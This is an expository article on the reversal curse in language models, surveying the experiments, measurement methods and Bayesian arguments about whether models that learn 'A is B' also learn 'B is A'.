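# The Reversal Curse and Inconsistent Knowledge in Language Models

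## What the reversal curse is and how it is measured

The reversal curse is the failure of a language model to produce a fact in one order after training on it in the other. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse* and tested it with invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." A person who has learned this sentence can answer both "Who is Daphne Barrington?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" The models trained on such sentences could often answer the first kind of question but did no better than chance on the second.

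In a training statement like this one, the first part (the name) is the source and the second part (the description) is the target. A forward question gives the source and asks for the target, and a reverse question does the opposite. The labels depend only on the order in the training text.

The effect still appears in models released after 2023. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-3.5-4B, a small reasoning-oriented model, on facts stated in one order. The model then correctly answered 81 to 100% of forward questions, depending on the dataset, and 0 to 3% of reverse ones. They capped its answers at 32 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning before the answer, so the result concerns direct recall.

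The reversal curse is interesting largely because of what it suggests about how language models store knowledge. A conventional database stores "X directed Y" once, and a user can look it up by director or by film. If a language model stores only a link from the director's name to the film, and none from the film to the director, it is harder to describe the model as having a single picture of the world that serves every question. Whether the evidence supports such a strong interpretation depends a good deal on exactly what the tests measure.

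### What training rewards

An autoregressive language model assigns probability to text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), each given only the tokens before it. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_L$ the model's probability is a product:

$$p(x_1, \dots, x_L) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Breaking a joint probability into conditional ones like this is called factorization, and it can be done in orders other than left to right. Next-token training runs real text through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to give the actual next token a higher probability.

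In the Daphne Barrington example, the name comes before the word "director", so training rewards the model for making the description likely after the name. Training also rewards predicting the name's own tokens, but nothing about the film precedes them, so this raises the probability of the name appearing at all. The model never has to produce "Daphne Barrington" with the film's title in view. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains that if $a$ always precedes $b$ in the data, training raises $p(b \mid a)$ but guarantees nothing about $p(a \mid b)$.

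A model trained on a fact in one direction isn't guaranteed to learn the reverse, but it might, because models regularly handle questions whose wording never occurred in their training text. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment.

Most of the experiments use fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a small, selected set of texts. Berglund and colleagues chose it over training a model from scratch because of the cost. Fine-tuning on invented facts also lets the experimenters know the order in which names appear, because they wrote every sentence about, for example, an invented director. With real facts, nobody outside the laboratory that trained a deployed model can tell how often its training data named a celebrity's mother before the celebrity.

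A model can also get a fact from the text it is currently reading, without any training. This is called in-context knowledge, and the reversal curse doesn't affect it. The curse concerns only in-weights knowledge, which the model acquires in training. Berglund and colleagues checked this by putting a statement in the prompt, along with three worked examples of the task, and asking for the statement in reverse. GPT-3 models of four sizes scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one of them. So the models could reverse a statement given in the prompt, but they could not retrieve one learned in training when asked for it in the reverse direction. In the discussion under the team's forum post, *LLMs trained on “A is B” fail to learn “B is A”*, a member of the team suggested that models can resemble people when reasoning from a prompt but not when reasoning from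 what they learned in training, and had a hunch that this difference would help in thinking about the models' internal world models.

Jeon and colleagues point out that writing out intermediate reasoning before answering can help a model use evidence it already has available, but does not by itself guarantee that the model will recall a fact from its weights when asked the reverse question.

### What counts as a valid inverse

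"A is B" and "B is A" are convenient but misleading shorthand for the reversal curse. Lv and colleagues complained that the concept had remained somewhat ambiguous since it was first described, and both they and Jeon and colleagues define it through a relation and its inverse. Suppose the training text states $s\,R\,t$, where $s$ is the source, $t$ is the target and $R$ is the relation between them. The inverse relation $R^{-1}$ holds between $t$ and $s$ exactly when $R$ holds between $s$ and $t$. A model shows the reversal curse on this fact if, after training on $s\,R\,t$ and on nothing that states the fact the other way, it can supply $t$ given $s$ and $R$ but cannot supply $s$ given $t$ and $R^{-1}$.

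Reversing a fact usually requires different wording. For example, "The capital of France is Paris" becomes a question about which country has Paris as its capital. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) describe the general case as going from "A has a feature B" to "B is a feature of A", rather than from "A is B" to "B is A".

Swapping the terms on either side of "is" can make a true statement false. "A dog is an animal" does not imply "an animal is a dog", because "is" here places one class inside a larger one. The correct inverse is something like "animals include dogs". A model that does not make this swap is right, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a test built only on such swaps may probe "inappropriate over-reversal".

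Readers of the linguistics blog Language Log raised this objection within days of the first paper. In the comments under the blog's post *The Reversal Curse* (2023), one reader defended the models' behaviour as "proper caution", since Socrates is a man but nobody concludes that "man" means the same as "Socrates". Others replied that the invented facts are not ambiguous in this way, because "the composer of" a named piece picks out one person and the definite article strongly suggests that "is" expresses identity. One commenter added that a system which always inferred "B is A" would be just as bad, since a reasoner should be able to distinguish the cases. The replies about the invented facts seem right, because the experimenters intended each description to fit exactly one person. They also paired names with descriptions at random, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes, so that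 the pairs would not conflict or overlap with what the models had already read.

A valid inverse question can have more than one correct answer. "Who is her son?" is a valid inverse of "who is his mother?" even if the woman has three sons, but a model may correctly name a son the scorer did not expect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, used 100,000 invented biographies. Many of those people share a birthday, so a question that gives only a birth date may have several correct answers. They therefore also asked questions that included more of a person's details, up to all six recorded ones, and the models still could not find the name.

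Psychologists have long found that people also have more trouble recalling a list backward than forward. Reciting the alphabet from Z to A, for example, is slow. But a memorised sequence is different from a relation with an inverse, and Berglund and colleagues say they know of no human ordering effect as stark as the one in their models.

### Exact match and likelihood

The simpler of the two usual measures is exact-match accuracy. The experimenters give the model a prompt and let it generate at temperature zero, so it always picks the most probable next token. They count the answer as correct only if it matches the expected string. Berglund and colleagues worded their test prompts differently from the training sentences, so repeating a memorised sentence would not be enough. With thirty names in a set, a model that picked one at random would score about 3%.

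Exact-match scoring can mark a correct description of Daphne Barrington as wrong because it is worded differently from the reference answer. Names don't have this problem, so the scoring is uneven when one direction asks for a description and the other for a name. For facts stated name first, the reverse question asks only for the name, so strict marking does not explain a reverse score near zero.

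A model could have learned something even if its exact-match score is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that fine-tuning had raised the probability of the correct name from one in a million to one in a thousand. Some other continuation would still be more probable, so the model would never output the name at temperature zero, and its exact-match score would stay at zero.

The other measure looks for gains of that sort. For each fact stated name first, Berglund and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model ten prompts containing the description, recorded the log-probability of the correct name after each, and took the average. They did the same with a wrong name drawn at random from the fine-tuning set. With $d$ for the description, $n$ for the right name and $n_r$ for the random one, the comparison is between

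$$P(n \mid d) \quad \text{and} \quad P(n_r \mid d).$$

Thirty facts give thirty such pairs per trained model. The team compared the averages with a paired t-test and the whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Neither test detected a difference in any of twelve training runs.

Comparing the right name's probability with that of a random name is the stricter test of the claim that the models learned nothing in reverse, because any consistent rise in the right name's probability would be evidence against the claim, even if the name never came near the top. Training on sentences about Daphne Barrington makes her name more probable in general, including after prompts about films. The random name should therefore come from the same training set, so that its probability has been raised in the same way. Otherwise, her name would be more probable for that reason alone, and the difference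 would look like reverse learning.

The likelihood test also helps check whether models fail at reversal only because "is" does not always express identity. A model that allowed for this ambiguity should still assign a somewhat higher probability to the right name than to a wrong one.

With only thirty pairs, both tests could miss a small gain. A deeper limit, which Berglund and colleagues concede, is that a model might in some sense have drawn the inference without showing it in its output, because language models learn to predict what people would write, which is not always what is true. Both tests measure only a model's output on particular prompts and don't examine its internal workings.

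### Three discoveries in 2023

Three groups reported the effect within weeks of one another, using quite different methods. In August, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, described a way to estimate how much a training text affects a particular output. They noticed that the texts that most influenced "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently put the office before the name. They then invented a president, Zorald Pfaff of the Republic of Astrobia. Sentences that put his name before his office had less influence, and the remaining influence did not change when the researchers deleted the office, which suggests that it came from the name alone.

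Mikita Balesni and Asa Cooper Stickland, two of Berglund's co-authors, came across the effect while working on an earlier paper about situational awareness in language models. The fine-tuning study that followed appeared on 21 September. Allen-Zhu and Li had circulated their paper inside Meta on 18 September, and it became public on 25 September. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies that each began with the person's name, then asked the models for the name. They reported virtually 0% accuracy on this task, which they called "inverse search". Accuracy improved only when they rewrote the biographies to put some of the details before the name.

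Each method has a different weakness. Fine-tuning on a few thousand short sentences does not closely resemble ordinary training. Influence functions address ordinary training but rely on a chain of approximations, and Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that models might generalise across word order by processes the method cannot capture. The from-scratch models were small compared with deployed systems and were trained mostly on formulaic text. Because the weaknesses differ, it would take a coincidence for all three methods to produce the same false result.

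### The wider family of inconsistencies

The reversal curse is one of a broader set of failures in which a model's answer depends on how a question is asked. Researchers had reported some of these by 2021, including answers that change when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. How often a model gives the same answer to two wordings of one question is usually called paraphrase consistency. Order can matter even when the relation isn't reversed. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on biographies that always named a person's employer before the employer's city. The model was almost always right when asked for the company and then the city, but accuracy fell drastically when it was asked for the city first, although the company alone determines the city. When an answer changes in such tests, the cause may be the wording rather than the model, since two paraphrases seldom mean precisely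 the same thing. That is much less likely with a reverse question about an invented director, which has one correct answer and a known training text.

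## What a coherent Bayesian predictor would do with a one-way fact

A model's failure on a reverse question counts against it only relative to some standard for what it should have done. Many people seem to have had such a standard before the experiments. In the discussion under the forum post by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter said they would have confidently predicted the opposite result for the largest models. They had assumed that training compresses text into abstractions, so that a model would store the link between the actor Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, once and could express it in many wordings. A member of the team replied that many of the AI researchers they had asked before publishing were surprised too.

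### The argument from perfect prediction

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the reasoning behind this expectation in two interviews in March 2023. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a system that learns to predict the next token could ever do more than match people. Sutskever replied that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" that produced it. He argued that a predictor can compress the statistics of text well only by representing what causes them. He thought a good enough predictor could also work out people's thoughts, feelings and ideas from what they write. In the other interview, with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang (*OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023), he described text as a projection of the world and concluded that a large network trained to predict it learns "a world model".

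For the reversal curse, it hardly matters whether a model learns the structure of the world or the structure of what people think and write about it. A critic on the blog New Savanna objected that Sutskever had confused the two, arguing that a model trained on text might approximate human concepts but has no access to the reality behind them. But anyone who thinks that Daphne Barrington directed a film also thinks that the film's director is Daphne Barrington, so a good model of the writers would link the two sentences just as a good model of the film industry would.

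Ray Solomonoff gave the idea a mathematical form in the 1960s. He described an ideal predictor that considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and averages their predictions. If some program does generate the data, the predictor's predictions converge on the right probabilities. No computer can run it exactly, because no general method can determine whether a given program will ever finish. Marcus Hutter later built a theory of ideal agents on Solomonoff's predictor.

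A Bayesian predictor works in the same way with whatever list of possibilities one chooses. Let $w$ range over possible states of the world ("worlds" for short), let $p(w)$ be the predictor's initial probability for each, and let $p(x \mid w)$ be the probability that world $w$ would give rise to the text $x$. The predictor's probability for the text is then

$$p(x) = \sum_{w} p(w)\, p(x \mid w).$$

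After observing $x$, the predictor updates the probability of each world to $p(w \mid x) = p(w)\,p(x \mid w)/p(x)$ and uses the new probabilities to predict the next text.

There is a precise sense in which no other predictor does better. Next-token training scores a model by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual text. Suppose that texts really do arise as the formula describes. Then the average loss of any other predictor $q$ exceeds the Bayesian predictor's by

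$$\sum_{x} p(x) \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \;\ge\; 0,$$

and the excess is zero only if $q(x) = p(x)$ for every text that can occur. A perfect predictor must therefore give the same outputs as the Bayesian one. The formula leaves open how it arrives at them, so strictly speaking the argument establishes that a perfect predictor behaves as if it averaged over worlds. It takes a further step to conclude that the predictor has an internal representation of them.

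### A worked example

Suppose thirty people are equally likely to have directed "A Journey Through Time", so each has an initial probability of 1/30, or about 0.033. A text about the film names the true director with probability 0.9 and otherwise names one of the thirty at random, possibly the true director. Writers choose between the two sentence orders by coin toss, so the order carries no information about who the director is.

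The first text is a forward sentence, "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." If she is the director, a text names her with probability $0.9 + 0.1/30 \approx 0.903$. If someone else is, a text names her with probability $0.1/30 \approx 0.0033$. The probability that she is the director therefore rises to

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{30} \times 0.903}{\tfrac{1}{30} \times 0.903 + \tfrac{29}{30} \times 0.0033} \approx 0.90.$$

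Now the next text begins in the reverse order, "The director of 'A Journey Through Time' is". The predictor allows both for the case in which Daphne is the director and for the case in which she isn't, and gives her name a probability of

$$0.903 \times 0.903 + 0.097 \times 0.0033 \approx 0.82.$$

Before the first sentence, this probability was 0.033. Each of the other 29 names now has a probability of about 0.006, so the right name is roughly 130 times as probable as any one wrong name. The likelihood test checks for this gap, which Berglund and colleagues did not find.

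The forward sentence changes the probabilities the predictor assigns to possible worlds. Without any rule for reversing sentences, the predictor uses those probabilities to determine the probability of every other sentence that depends on who directed the film, including the reversed sentence and sentences in other languages.

### Coherence over strings and coherence over claims

A model that fails this test has not broken any rule of probability. An autoregressive model's next-token probabilities always multiply into one joint distribution over strings of text, whatever its weights, so the model is coherent over strings. The forward and reverse sentences are different strings, and the rules of probability allow a model to assign a high probability to one and a low probability to the other.

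Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, illustrate the problem with a text of two tokens. Left-to-right training raises $p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_1)$. By the chain rule of probability this equals $p(x_1 \mid x_2)\,p(x_2)$, yet a model that does well on the first expression can do badly on the second. This doesn't violate the chain rule, because the test measures a different probability. The chain rule's $p(x_1 \mid x_2)$ is the probability that the name, $x_1$, came before the description, $x_2$. When an experimenter puts the description first in a prompt, the model gives the probability that the name comes after it.

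A model with the reversal curse may do very well on the chain rule's version. Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model gives the description a probability of 0.5 after Daphne's name and 0.001 after each of the other 29 names, and that all thirty names are equally likely to open a sentence. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a sentence ending with the description began with her name is $0.5/(0.5 + 29 \times 0.001) \approx 0.95$. Anyone could extract the answer by trying each name and comparing the scores. The model still fails the reverse question, because the film comes before the name in that string.

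Coherence over claims also requires sentences that state the same fact to have linked probabilities, so that evidence for one raises the probability of the other. The construction of an autoregressive model doesn't guarantee this. One commenter on the forum post borrowed the term "denormalization" from database design, where it means copying a piece of data into every record that uses it instead of keeping it in one place. If a family's address appears separately in each member's record, someone can update one copy and leave the others wrong. A network that stored a fact separately for each context could have the same problem. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of networks, found the result unsurprising for a related reason. In his comments under the post by Berglund and colleagues, he described the stored fact as an entry in a look-up table that leads from A to B, and said that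 going from B to A would require a separate entry.

### The result as a refutation

In September 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, treated the reversal curse as close to a refutation of the whole approach. He wrote that a single counterexample is enough in mathematics. The numbers 3, 5 and 7 fit the conjecture that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 disproves it. He thought people paid too much attention to what language models get right, and called the models "pointillistic", meaning that their answers depend on the exact details of the question and the contents of the training set.

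Marcus also connected the result to an older dispute. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that anyone who really understands the world can think of *a* in relation to *b* and of *b* in relation to *a*, and that the neural networks of the time gave no reason to expect this. Marcus argued in his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) that networks without explicit variables cannot reliably extend a universal rule beyond the space of their training examples. "If A is B, then B is A" (with "is" meaning identity) is such a rule, because it holds for any A and B. He also rejected the defence that people have trouble with recall too, on the grounds that nobody would want a calculator to be worse at awkward multiplications just because people are.

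The counterexample does refute one claim, that training on a vast number of facts stated in both orders is enough to make a model apply symmetry to each new fact it learns. Using it against Sutskever's argument takes more steps:

1. A model with a Bayesian world model uses it on every prompt, including prompts unlike its training text.
2. A Bayesian predictor that has the forward sentence as evidence makes the right name more probable on the reverse prompt.
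3. Fine-tuning on the forward sentence gives a model that evidence.
4. In the experiments, the right name does not become more probable on the reverse prompt.
5. The models in the experiments predict text well enough that they would have a Bayesian world model if the argument from perfect prediction were sound.

The first four claims together imply that the tested models have no Bayesian world model. The fifth makes this an objection to the argument from perfect prediction. The fourth is an experimental finding, and each of the others is open to an objection.

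### Prompts unlike the training text

Average log loss weights each kind of text by how often it occurs, so errors on rare kinds of text raise it very little. In the worked example, a predictor could match the Bayesian one on forward sentences but treat all thirty names as equally likely after a reverse opening. Once the first sentence about Daphne has appeared, this predictor's loss on a reverse text is on average about 2.3 nats higher than the Bayesian predictor's (a nat is the unit of log loss with natural logarithms). If one text in a thousand uses the reverse order, the average difference is 0.0023 nats per text. If none does, as with an invented fact that the experimenters only ever state name first, the two predictors have the same average loss.

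Sutskever made a similar point about pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, when Patel interviewed him again in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). He said it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pre-training data, and that any given mistake might come from a chance lack of support in that data.

This objection correctly explains how next-token training could fail to produce the link between two sentences. But a model without the link still lacks a world model, here meaning a representation it can use to answer every question about the facts, including questions phrased unlike the training text. The reverse prompts are also fairly ordinary. A large model has been trained on the question "Who directed this film?" many times with other films, and the only new part is this film followed by this director's name.

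### What people write and what is true

Because language models learn to predict what people write and not what is true, Berglund and colleagues rest their case on a regularity in the text. Write $n = d$ for a sentence that gives a name and then a description, and let $D$ be the distribution of training text. They claim that if $n = d$ occurs in $D$, then

$$P_D(d = n) > P_D(d' = n'),$$

where $n'$ and $d'$ are a name and a description that both occur in the text but that the researchers have paired at random. People often vary the order in which they mention things, so a pairing that appears one way round is more likely than a random pairing to appear the other way round. A learner that had picked this up, which they call a good meta-learner, would raise the probability of the reverse sentence without doing any logic. The worked example concerns writing in the same way. The figure of 0.82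 is the chance that a text names Daphne, and it is lower than the 0.90 probability that she is the director because writers make mistakes.

Some commenters on the forum post by Berglund and colleagues doubted that the evidence favours the reverse sentence. One granted that "A is B" is some evidence for "B is A", but pointed out that the absence of "B is A" from the training data is evidence against it. Another imagined hearing 20,000 people say "A is B" and nobody say "B is A", which might lead a listener to conclude that one isn't supposed to say "B is A".

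These are good reasons to expect reverse sentences to be rare. But the test prompt already supplies the description, so the model only has to predict which name follows, and the rarity of such openings does not affect that prediction. The absence of reverse sentences matters only if it suggests that they do not depend on who the director is.

A Bayesian predictor can allow for this possibility too. Suppose it assigns a probability of only 0.1 to reverse sentences having anything to do with the real director, and otherwise treats all thirty names as equally likely. The right name then has a probability of $0.1 \times 0.82 + 0.9 \times 0.033 \approx 0.11$, and each wrong name has about 0.03. Even then, the right name is more than three times as probable as any wrong one.

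The same reasoning covers asymmetric relations. If "A mothered B" is true, "B mothered A" is almost certainly false. But as one commenter noted, a model should still form some association from B to A, because sentences like "B knows A" and "B is related to A" have become more likely.

### Fine-tuning as evidence

Each fine-tuning step directly raises only the probability of the training sentence's own tokens, and any effect on other sentences is a by-product. The step does not update the probabilities of possible worlds by Bayes' rule.

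Putting the sentence in the prompt is much closer to Bayesian conditioning than training on it, because everything the model predicts afterwards is conditional on the sentence. Models pass the reversal test in this setting. A fixed model's joint distribution therefore links the two claims within one text, where the forward sentence makes the matching reverse sentence probable later on. The process that turns training sentences into weights does not behave like a Bayesian predictor.

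One commenter concluded that the fine-tuning experiment showed the limits of fine-tuning more than the limits of the model. The commenter argued that a strong model has already learned that Daphne Barrington is a private person or a made-up name, and fine-tuning has to overcome that. The commenter predicted that for very strong models, order would matter less, and perhaps not at all, if the facts were in the pre-training text. A member of the team expected pre-training to give much the same result as fine-tuning, and cited the influence-function study by Grosse and colleagues. The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained from scratch also failed on reversed questions, although they were much smaller than the ones the commenter had in mind. A prior against the new facts about Daphne does not explain the asymmetry very well, because it should make the forward questions harder too.

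The objection may also weaken the case for Bayesian world models. Pre-training uses the same kind of step as fine-tuning, and it is how a model learns nearly everything it knows about the world. If these steps are not Bayesian conditioning, there is little reason to expect the final weights to reflect what a Bayesian predictor would have concluded from the training text, unless the model gets close to the lowest possible loss.

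### How close to the limit

No trained model has reached that minimum, so Marcus's comparison with the odd numbers does not apply to the careful version of Sutskever's argument. The number 9 can refute a claim about all odd numbers because it is one of them, but the careful version concerns only perfect predictors, so an imperfect predictor's failure cannot refute it. Because the argument applies only at the limit, however, it guarantees nothing about any existing model. Experiments are needed to find out how closely real models approximate a Bayesian predictor, and on which questions.

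Models also won't necessarily approach the limit evenly. A commenter on the forum post pointed out that a function can be easy to compute and its inverse very hard. For example, raising a number to a power in certain finite number systems is easy, but recovering the exponent is so hard that cryptographers rely on it. The reverse question about thirty directors isn't hard in this sense, since trying each name in turn would answer it. But a model that has to answer immediately, with every name it has learned as a candidate, can't search this way.

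Another commenter thought the reversal curse was no reason to believe that machine learning cannot lead to artificial general intelligence. The commenter suggested that a system at that level that learned A is B would probably also know that B is A, and that this ability might appear suddenly instead of growing steadily with scale. Jeon and colleagues (2026) saw no sign of this in a small current model, where reverse recall stayed at 3% or below, but their result cannot settle what the largest models do. Sutskever seems to have become more cautious about how well models generalise. In the 2025 interview with Patel, he still described pre-training data as the world "as projected by people onto text", but he also said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". The second remark is compatible with his 2023 argument, which was about what it takes to predict text well enough.

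### Whether the standard is worth meeting

One commenter on the post by Berglund and colleagues accepted that models fall short of the ideal but questioned the ideal itself. The commenter's "Approximator's Counter" holds that if a system departs from an idealised standard and nothing important gets worse as a result, the departure may discredit the standard. The commenter argued that hardly anyone cares about Mary Lee Pfeiffer in her own right, and that if people started asking who her son is, the answer would soon appear in training text. The commenter also argued that a model that represented "A is B" and "B is A" identically would lose information, because the two often suggest different things to a listener.

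The second point is true, but coherence over claims does not require identical representations. The predictor in the worked example could expect the two orders to occur in quite different contexts and frequencies, as long as evidence about the director affects its predictions for both.

On the first point, a member of the team agreed that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders. But someone who wants to use a model for original research may need facts that appear rarely because they are new, underrated or misunderstood. The same person illustrated the wider ability with an example that involves no reversal. Suppose the results of many flips of one coin are scattered across unrelated training documents, each worded differently. A Bayesian predictor would combine them and conclude that the coin is probably fair, or probably biased, even if no document mentions more than one flip.

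## Fine-tuning experiments on invented facts

Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions for invented celebrities, then randomly sorted the resulting facts into three sets of thirty. In one set, every training sentence put the name first, as with Daphne Barrington. In another, every sentence put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Facts in the third set appeared in both orders, in separate documents, as a hint that such facts hold in both directions. Each document was one short sentence about one person. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on all 3,600 documents together, with thirty paraphrases of each fact in each order used.

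The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, gave the right name for 96.7% of forward prompts about the description-first facts. It gave the right description for 50.0% of forward prompts about the name-first facts, partly because a description is harder to match word for word. On reverse prompts, it scored 0.1% for the description-first facts and 0.0% for the name-first facts.

The questions "Who composed 'Abyssal Melodies'?" and "Who directed 'A Journey Through Time'?" both give a description and ask for a name. The model correctly answered 96.7% of questions like the first and none like the second. It learned both sets of facts in the same training run, and the facts were assigned to the sets at random. The only systematic difference was that the training sentences put the description before the name in the first set and after it in the second, so the experiment is a clean test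 of whether that order causes the gap in accuracy.

### How large an effect the test could have missed

In one run of the largest model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right name and −10.28 for a random one, so each typically had a probability of about three in 100,000. The Bayesian predictor in the worked example made the right name about 130 times as probable as any wrong one, a gap of 4.9 nats. Berglund and colleagues' p-values imply that the standard error of the measured gap was between 0.5 and 0.8 nats in eleven of their twelve runs, so their tests would very likely have detected a gap that large.

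A more sceptical Bayesian predictor, which assigns only a 10% probability to reverse sentences depending on the real director, would produce a gap of about 1.3 nats. A single run could have missed a gap of that size. But in eleven of the twelve runs the right name was slightly less probable than the random one, so the combined results show no sign of even a small gain. The runs all used the same thirty facts, though, so they aren't twelve independent tests.

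### Attempts to make the models generalise

Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a negative result is hard to establish rigorously, because some setting they never tried might have worked. They tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million weights to 175 billion, and all failed. On the smallest one, they tried twenty combinations of learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) and batch size (how many documents each step uses). They tried twelve more on Llama-7b, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout. They had included the paraphrases because their earlier work found that varied wordings help models generalise from stated facts.

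A larger experiment tested whether the dataset had been too small by training the smallest GPT-3 model on 40,000 documents, with a hundred facts per set and a hundred paraphrases of each. The model then recalled 99.9% of names in the trained direction and none in reverse. The experiment was run only once. The model's score for recalling descriptions fell to 9.8%, possibly because the more varied wording made an exact match less likely.

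### Why the scores fall below chance

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for the score of zero, which is worse than random guessing would achieve. They repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and compared the probabilities it gave to the right name and to three wrong ones. Guessing would give 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored near zero because it always gave higher probabilities to names it had learned to produce in training, whatever description the prompt contained.

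Fine-tuning on description-first facts complicates the exact-match result because it teaches the model to follow a description with one of the names from that set, which could hide a weak link from a film to Daphne Barrington. This tendency could also affect the likelihood test. Berglund and colleagues drew the random name from the fine-tuning set, and if they sometimes drew it from the description-first facts, it had an advantage over the right name.

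Two other experiments avoid the problem. In one, Berglund and colleagues used prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts only a string of numerical vectors in front of the prompt. They trained Llama-7b this way on thirty versions of the sentence about Daphne Barrington, then measured how well it predicted her name after her own description and after descriptions of other people. The name is the same in both cases, so its general popularity cannot affect the comparison. The model predicted her name no better after her own description than after the others. But this experiment used only one fact, and prompt tuning is less like ordinary training than fine-tuning is.

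In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same celebrities. To address the habit, they also trained it to output randomly chosen names from the dataset with no description in front, so that it practiced producing all of them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model still could not answer the reverse questions.

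### Reversed instructions

In Experiment 3, Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on instructions instead of biographical facts. One dataset put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and the other put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). A typical question was "What was your favorite book as a child?", with the answer "Charlotte's Web".

Each dataset had 1,100 such instructions. For 1,000 of them, the training text also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model could learn to carry out the instructions. The test measured whether the model gave the specified answers to the other 100 questions, which were forward questions for the first dataset and reverse questions for the second.

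Llama-1 models of three sizes scored above 80% when the instructions had put the question first and below 7% when they had put the answer first. Even 7% is better than chance. Berglund and colleagues attribute this to the subject matter, since a model that answers a question about books with any book title it has learned will occasionally be right.

The results show that the effect also occurs with instructions to give a certain answer to a certain question. These instructions do not use "is", so doubts about whether "is" expresses identity cannot explain the failure.

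### The same facts in the prompt

The most important control put the fact in the prompt, and the GPT-3 models reversed it almost perfectly. This rules out several simple explanations, such as that the models don't understand what directing a film involves or can't produce an unfamiliar name. However, the prompt contained little besides the fact, so the models barely had to search for it.

In a harder comparison, Lampinen and colleagues put the entire training set into the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash then answered the reverse questions almost perfectly, but it scored near zero after fine-tuning on the same sentences. Since the information was the same, the difference must come from whether the model was fine-tuned on it or read it in the prompt. Prompting had a smaller but still noticeable advantage in their tests with nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".

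Models seem to learn to reverse facts in context through training, rather than having this ability from the start. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes tests in which small GPT-2-style models read a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and then had to complete a statement of the relation in reverse. These models tended to prefer a wrong answer even though the context contained the fact, while Mistral, a more extensively trained model, largely avoided this error.

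### Many facts in both orders

Thirty facts in both orders may be too few to teach a model that relations have inverses. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) used far more. They trained small models from scratch on statements about 1,000 invented entities and 20 relations, each with an inverse. The training text contained 20,000 forward statements and 19,800 of their reversals, and the remaining 200 reversals were used for the test. One training sequence in eight showed a fact and its reversal together.

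The models recalled the forward facts and could reverse a fact given in context, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals with no help from context. A Bayesian predictor might start with some uncertainty about whether reverse sentences depend on the same facts as forward ones, but nearly a thousand matching pairs for each relation would remove most of that uncertainty.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people, along with reverse questions and answers about half of them. They then tested the models on the same kinds of question about the other half. Accuracy stayed near zero, even for questions that asked only for a first name, and even in versions where each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in shuffled order. Models trained on biographies this varied correctly answered over 96% of forward questions about people whose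 questions were not in the training data.

Current pre-trained models behave similarly. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, an open Google model, on three datasets, including the invented celebrities. The training data included many facts in both directions, but with ordinary next-token training, reverse accuracy on the remaining facts was near 0%. The Qwen model that Jeon and colleagues tested, from a different family, did about as badly.

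*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) reports one possible counterexample. Qwen2.5-1.5B first memorised 100 pairs of mothers and children, always with the mother first and a placeholder token between them. It then learned the reverse wording, "B is the child of A", for 50 of the pairs and was tested with that wording on the other 50. It generalised to these to some extent, and did better when it had memorised the pairs more thoroughly. The result is preliminary and covers one relation in one small model. If it holds up, it may matter that the model memorised all the pairs before learning the reverse wording.

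### Latent learning

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues see the reversal curse as one case of a wider failure. They borrow the term "latent learning" from experiments on rats in mazes between the 1920s and the 1940s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed. When the experimenters later returned the rats to the maze hungry, the rats ran straight to the food, so they had learned where it was before they needed it.

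Lampinen and colleagues tested models for the same ability with a task that does not involve reversal. They invented codebooks that translate input symbols into output symbols. The training text gave complete definitions of the codebooks and exercises that used them to encode strings, but for some codebooks the exercises never used certain entries. The models could recite these entries as part of the definition and could use them when the definition was in their context. But when they had to encode a string with those entries from memory, they did no better than chance.

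If the two failures have the same cause, "direction-dependent" is too narrow a description of a model's knowledge. The codebook models had learned each entry in the same direction as the test, but they failed because they had to use the entry in a way they had not been trained to. A world model should handle both cases.

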